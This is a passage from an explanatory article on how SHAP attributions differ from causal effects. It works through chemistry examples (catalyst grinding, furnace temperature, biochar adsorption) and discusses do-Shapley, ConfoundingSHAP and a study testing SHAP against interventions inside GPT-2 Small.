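"Channel 2 affects the result" can mean that changing the number in the input file changes the model's output, or that changing something in the laboratory changes the outcome. For the model *x*₁ − *x*₂, adding 1 to channel 2 in the file lowers the output by 1, but raising the real background by 1 raises both channels equally and leaves the output unchanged.

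This difference also provides a bench test for suspected suppressors. A technician can vary the humidity around a powder without changing its acetone content. The classifier's predictions should hold steady if it uses humidity to correct the peak, but will shift if it treats humidity as a sign of contamination.

Janzing and colleagues' case for marginal SHAP rests on the same distinction. The real properties of a sample may influence one another, but the numbers that enter the model do not, since editing one entry in a file leaves the other entries alone. The effect of setting some of the numbers is therefore

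$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Marginal SHAP therefore measures causal effects in a precise sense, but only effects on the model's output.

A confounded example shows why an attribution is little evidence of what causes the yield in the laboratory. Suppose chemists make half their catalyst batches from a pure metal salt and half from a cheap one. The pure salt gives a yield of 75% and the cheap one 65%. The chemists grind 90% of the pure-salt batches for a long time and 90% of the cheap-salt batches for a short time, but grinding time has no effect on the yield. Nobody records which salt went into each batch.

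Long-ground batches average 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 65 = 74%, and short-ground batches average 66%. A model whose only input is the grinding time will predict these averages. Marginal SHAP attributes +4 percentage points to long grinding, relative to the overall average of 70%. Changing the entry from "short" to "long" raises the prediction by 8 points, but grinding a real batch for longer would not affect the outcome.

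If the chemists had recorded the salt, a good model would use it, and the attribution to grinding would fall to about zero. But to think of recording it, they would first have to suspect that it mattered.

A feature can also affect the outcome and receive no attribution. Suppose a higher furnace temperature increases a catalyst's surface area, and only the surface area affects the yield directly. A model trained on both features can predict the yield from surface area alone. If it does, marginal SHAP gives temperature an attribution of zero, even though raising the temperature would increase the yield.

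### Shapley values for causes

The do-Shapley value, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, is meant for questions about the real outcome. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give its value function as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

This is the average outcome if someone sets the features in *S* to the sample's values and lets everything downstream respond. Their example is a salary that depends on age, education and seniority. Marginal SHAP ignores that education leads to seniority. Conditional SHAP accounts for this but also treats education as if it could change a person's age.

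The furnace example illustrates the same differences numerically. Suppose a batch's temperature, surface area and yield are each one unit above average. The surface area closely follows the temperature, and the model has learned the true rule for the yield.

| What determines the yield | Feature | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | do-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface area, which depends on temperature | Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
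| | Surface area | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Temperature; surface area is a by-product | Temperature | 1 | about 0.5 | 1 |
| | Surface area | 0 | about 0.5 | 0 |

Conditional SHAP hardly distinguishes the two situations. Marginal SHAP distinguishes them, but it assigns temperature an attribution of zero in the first, where temperature is a real cause. The do-Shapley values are correct in both because the researcher has supplied the causal graph, which specifies whether surface area affects the yield.

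Besides the graph, Parafita and colleagues require that the effects be identifiable, meaning that the graph and the recorded data together determine them. When the salt is unrecorded, the effect of grinding is not identifiable, because the same data could come from a laboratory where grinding works and the salt doesn't matter. The method also requires every combination of feature values to have some chance of occurring.

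Computing the values used to require a separate formula, with its own fitted models, for each set of features. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single causal model, structured by the graph, to reproduce the data. They then set features in it and simulate the effects. If an effect is identifiable and the model reproduces the data exactly, the simulated effect matches the real one.

When temperature acts only through surface area, fixing the area makes the temperature irrelevant, so the set containing only the area and the set containing both have the same value. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, save time by grouping such equivalent sets and evaluating each group once. With *d* features, the number of groups ranges from about *d*, when the features form a simple chain, to 2 to the power *d* in the worst case. They also prove that if the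 effect of each single feature is identifiable, so is the effect of every set. A researcher can therefore check whether just the *d* single-feature effects are identifiable before training anything.

Do-Shapley values suit process settings such as temperature, and perhaps molecular structure, but not spectra. Acetone causes the peak at 1,715 cm⁻¹, and changing the detector's reading would not change the amount of acetone in the powder. A feature that doesn't cause the outcome, directly or through other features, gets zero, so every wavelength gets zero. Martin and Haufe note that both features in the breakfast example also get zero. They also tried causal Shapley values, a variant that replaces the real outcome with the model's output, and a large breakfast again got a negative value.

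*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) also uses Shapley values, but to measure confounding itself between a treatment and an outcome. For example, if doctors give a cancer drug more often to patients with advanced disease, a direct comparison of survival between treated and untreated patients is biased. For each set of patient characteristics, the method calculates how much bias remains after adjusting for that set alone. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide the total among the characteristics.

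In the catalyst example, long grinding is the treatment. The direct comparison shows a difference of 8 percentage points, but the true effect is 0, so the bias is 8 points. If the chemists had recorded only the salt, ConfoundingSHAP would attribute all 8 points to the salt. An ordinary SHAP plot of a yield model would also rank the salt first, but it would do so even if the chemists had chosen grinding times at random and the salt had caused no bias.

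ConfoundingSHAP assumes that adjusting for all the recorded characteristics gives the correct answer, so it can't detect the salt if nobody recorded it. A value of zero is also ambiguous, because two confounders can bias a comparison in opposite directions and cancel out. The method explains a comparison between treatments, not a classifier, so it can't show whether the technician's model relies on humidity.

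### A test against direct interventions

Chemists can rarely intervene on one feature at a time, but researchers who study language models can. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with direct interventions inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a list of features, in this case 32,768, most of which are inactive at any moment.

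They trained two small classifiers, called probes, on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The linear probe classified 76% of the reviews correctly, and an MLP with 32 hidden units, which used only 116 of the features, classified 74% correctly. They explained both probes with SHAP (exact for the linear probe, DeepSHAP for the MLP), Integrated Gradients, and a simpler method that multiplies a feature's deviation from the baseline by the gradient.

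They then increased the activity of each of the 116 features inside the language model, one at a time, and recorded how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between the attributions and these effects. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
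|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods (identical) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| MLP | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| MLP | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| MLP | Gradient times deviation | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| MLP | Size of input weights | −0.01 | – |

Xie and Al-Moubayed count six significant results out of 15. The three attribution methods reduce to the same formula for the linear probe, so only four of 11 distinct results are significant. The attributions were somewhat related to the size of the effects but not to their direction. On the MLP, the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than they did with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace an intervention.

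That conclusion is sound, but the test put SHAP at a disadvantage because the attributions explain the probes, while the interventions measure effects on the language model. A probe can rely on a feature that the language model barely uses when it chooses the next word, or use one feature to cancel another. A low correlation is therefore evidence against reading the attributions as causes in the language model, but not evidence that they describe the probe inaccurately.

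The second problem is that Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random draws from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is nearly random. Such averages could hardly predict direction, even if the values for single sentences were accurate. The plain weights, which lack this random factor, had a correlation of 0.41. The three attribution methods used the same sentences and background, so they shared the same sampling error, which probably inflated their agreement.

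SHAP values for single sentences did somewhat better on direction than the averaged values, but they still correlated only weakly with the effect of switching a feature off. Among the features active in a sentence, the average correlation was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the MLP, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged values.

In a last experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew the source of any change in sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another, simpler reason may be that most features are inactive in most sentences, so a feature turned off by the deletion looks much like the background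 and gets little attribution.

### Causal claims in published chemistry

Chemists often describe SHAP results in causal language. Much of this language concerns biochar, a charcoal made by heating plant waste with little oxygen (pyrolysis), which can remove pollutants from water. Ge (2025) lists among its highlights that pyrolysis temperature "dominates adsorption, according to SHAP analysis data". *Unveiling the drives behind tetracycline adsorption capacity with biochar through machine learning* applies SHAP to a random forest and recommends the results for identifying "vital control parameters". These kinds of data sets usually pool measurements from many laboratories. If the laboratories with the hottest furnaces also used different plant waste from the others, a high attribution to temperature could partly reflect the type of waste.

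*How machine learning can help select capping layers to suppress perovskite degradation* used SHAP to explain a model of how long solar-cell films last under different protective layers. It names few hydrogen-bond donors and a small polar surface area as the top factors "determining stability". The most stable material had zero for both, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't show which property matters, or whether either does.

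Causal claims are easier to defend when the experimenter sets the feature. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Assisted Modeling of Malachite Green Adsorption onto SBA-15–Zn–Fe Composite* explains an MLP that predicts how much dye remains in water. Contact time was the most important input, at 49% by a measure based on shuffling each input, and the paper suggests that this may reflect adsorption sites gradually filling up. Chemists normally choose the contact time, and the dye concentration fell over time in the experiments, which is good evidence that time matters. The importance score adds little to that evidence, and neither the score nor the measurements show that filling sites are the mechanism.

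Other recent papers state these limits. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) notes that its Shapley values describe the model and "not causal chemical effects". *Interpretable Machine Learning of Hydrogen Production from Reactive Molecular Dynamics Simulations* adds that a feature's importance can reflect correlation with unobserved drivers. In one of its models, the amount of hydrogen produced so far carried almost all the predictive information. This is useful for forecasting, but adding hydrogen from outside would not make the reaction produce more.

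Critics have raised two objections, the first being that the rankings themselves are unreliable. Takefuji (2025), in *Reassessing Machine Learning Techniques for Electrocatalyst Design*, commented on a fuel-cell review that described a neural network explained with SHAP. Gu and Zhang (2025), in *Response to [Reassessing Machine Learning Techniques for Electrocatalyst Design]*, agreed that feature importance has no definitive ground truth, but replied that the original study had compared several explanation methods and added experiments. Takefuji, in *Critical evaluation of feature importance assessment in FFNN-based models* (2025), objects to treating a neural network's accurate predictions of solvent properties as a sign that its feature importances are also accurate.

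The other objection is that even a reliable ranking of features does not reveal causes. *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* says that a high SHAP value does not establish that a feature causes toxicity, and asks for independent evidence such as experiments or data on how a compound interacts with its biological target. Ullah, Ayaz and Shah (2026), writing about biochar, similarly recommend drawing a causal graph before modelling and treating top-ranked features as hypotheses to test by experiment, according to a summary by Biochar Today.

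SHAP's own documentation contains the same warning. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Lundberg, cautions against using SHAP to decide what to change in the world.

The same habit occurs outside chemistry. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or a similar method, LIME, and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data and not just the model. In simulations with simple linear relationships, SHAP values often had the wrong sign even when all the features were independent. A SHAP value depends on whether the feature is above or below its average, so a feature that always raises the outcome gets a negative value in half the samples. Dividing the SHAP value by the feature's difference from its average helps, because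 for a linear model this gives the feature's weight. For channel 2 the result is −1, which is the correct weight but gives no information about the analyte.

An older dispute about a random forest, which did not involve SHAP, suggests comparing a model trained on chemical properties with one trained on random numbers. Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Reaction Performance in C–N Cross-Coupling Using Machine Learning*, predicted reaction yields from computed properties of the reagents. Chuang and Keiser (2018), in *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*, objected that the study's design could not distinguish between these two kinds of model. Random numbers can work if each reagent keeps its own, because the model can then use them to identify the reagent. Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, in *Response to Comment on “Predicting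 reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine ...”*, answered that the chemical properties did significantly better on reactions outside the training data. If random numbers predict yields as well as the chemical properties do, a ranking of those properties is no evidence of a mechanism. If they predict worse, the properties contain information that applies to new reagents, though not necessarily the cause of the yield.

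To support the claim about pyrolysis temperature, a chemist could divide one batch of plant waste into twelve portions and char three at each of four temperatures, in random order and for the same length of time. The chemist would then measure how much pollutant each portion removes from the same solution. A clear trend would show that temperature affects adsorption for this waste, regardless of which feature SHAP ranked first. To show that temperature acts through surface area, the chemist would need a second experiment that varies surface area at a constant temperature.

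Molecular descriptors are harder to test because chemists can't always change one without changing others. Replacing an O–H group with O–CH₃ removes a hydrogen-bond donor, but it also reduces the polar surface area by about 11 Å² and makes the molecule larger. An experiment can show that this replacement makes a film last longer. To attribute the improvement to the missing donor, the chemist would need further pairs of molecules in which the surface area and size change by similar amounts while the number of donors stays the same.
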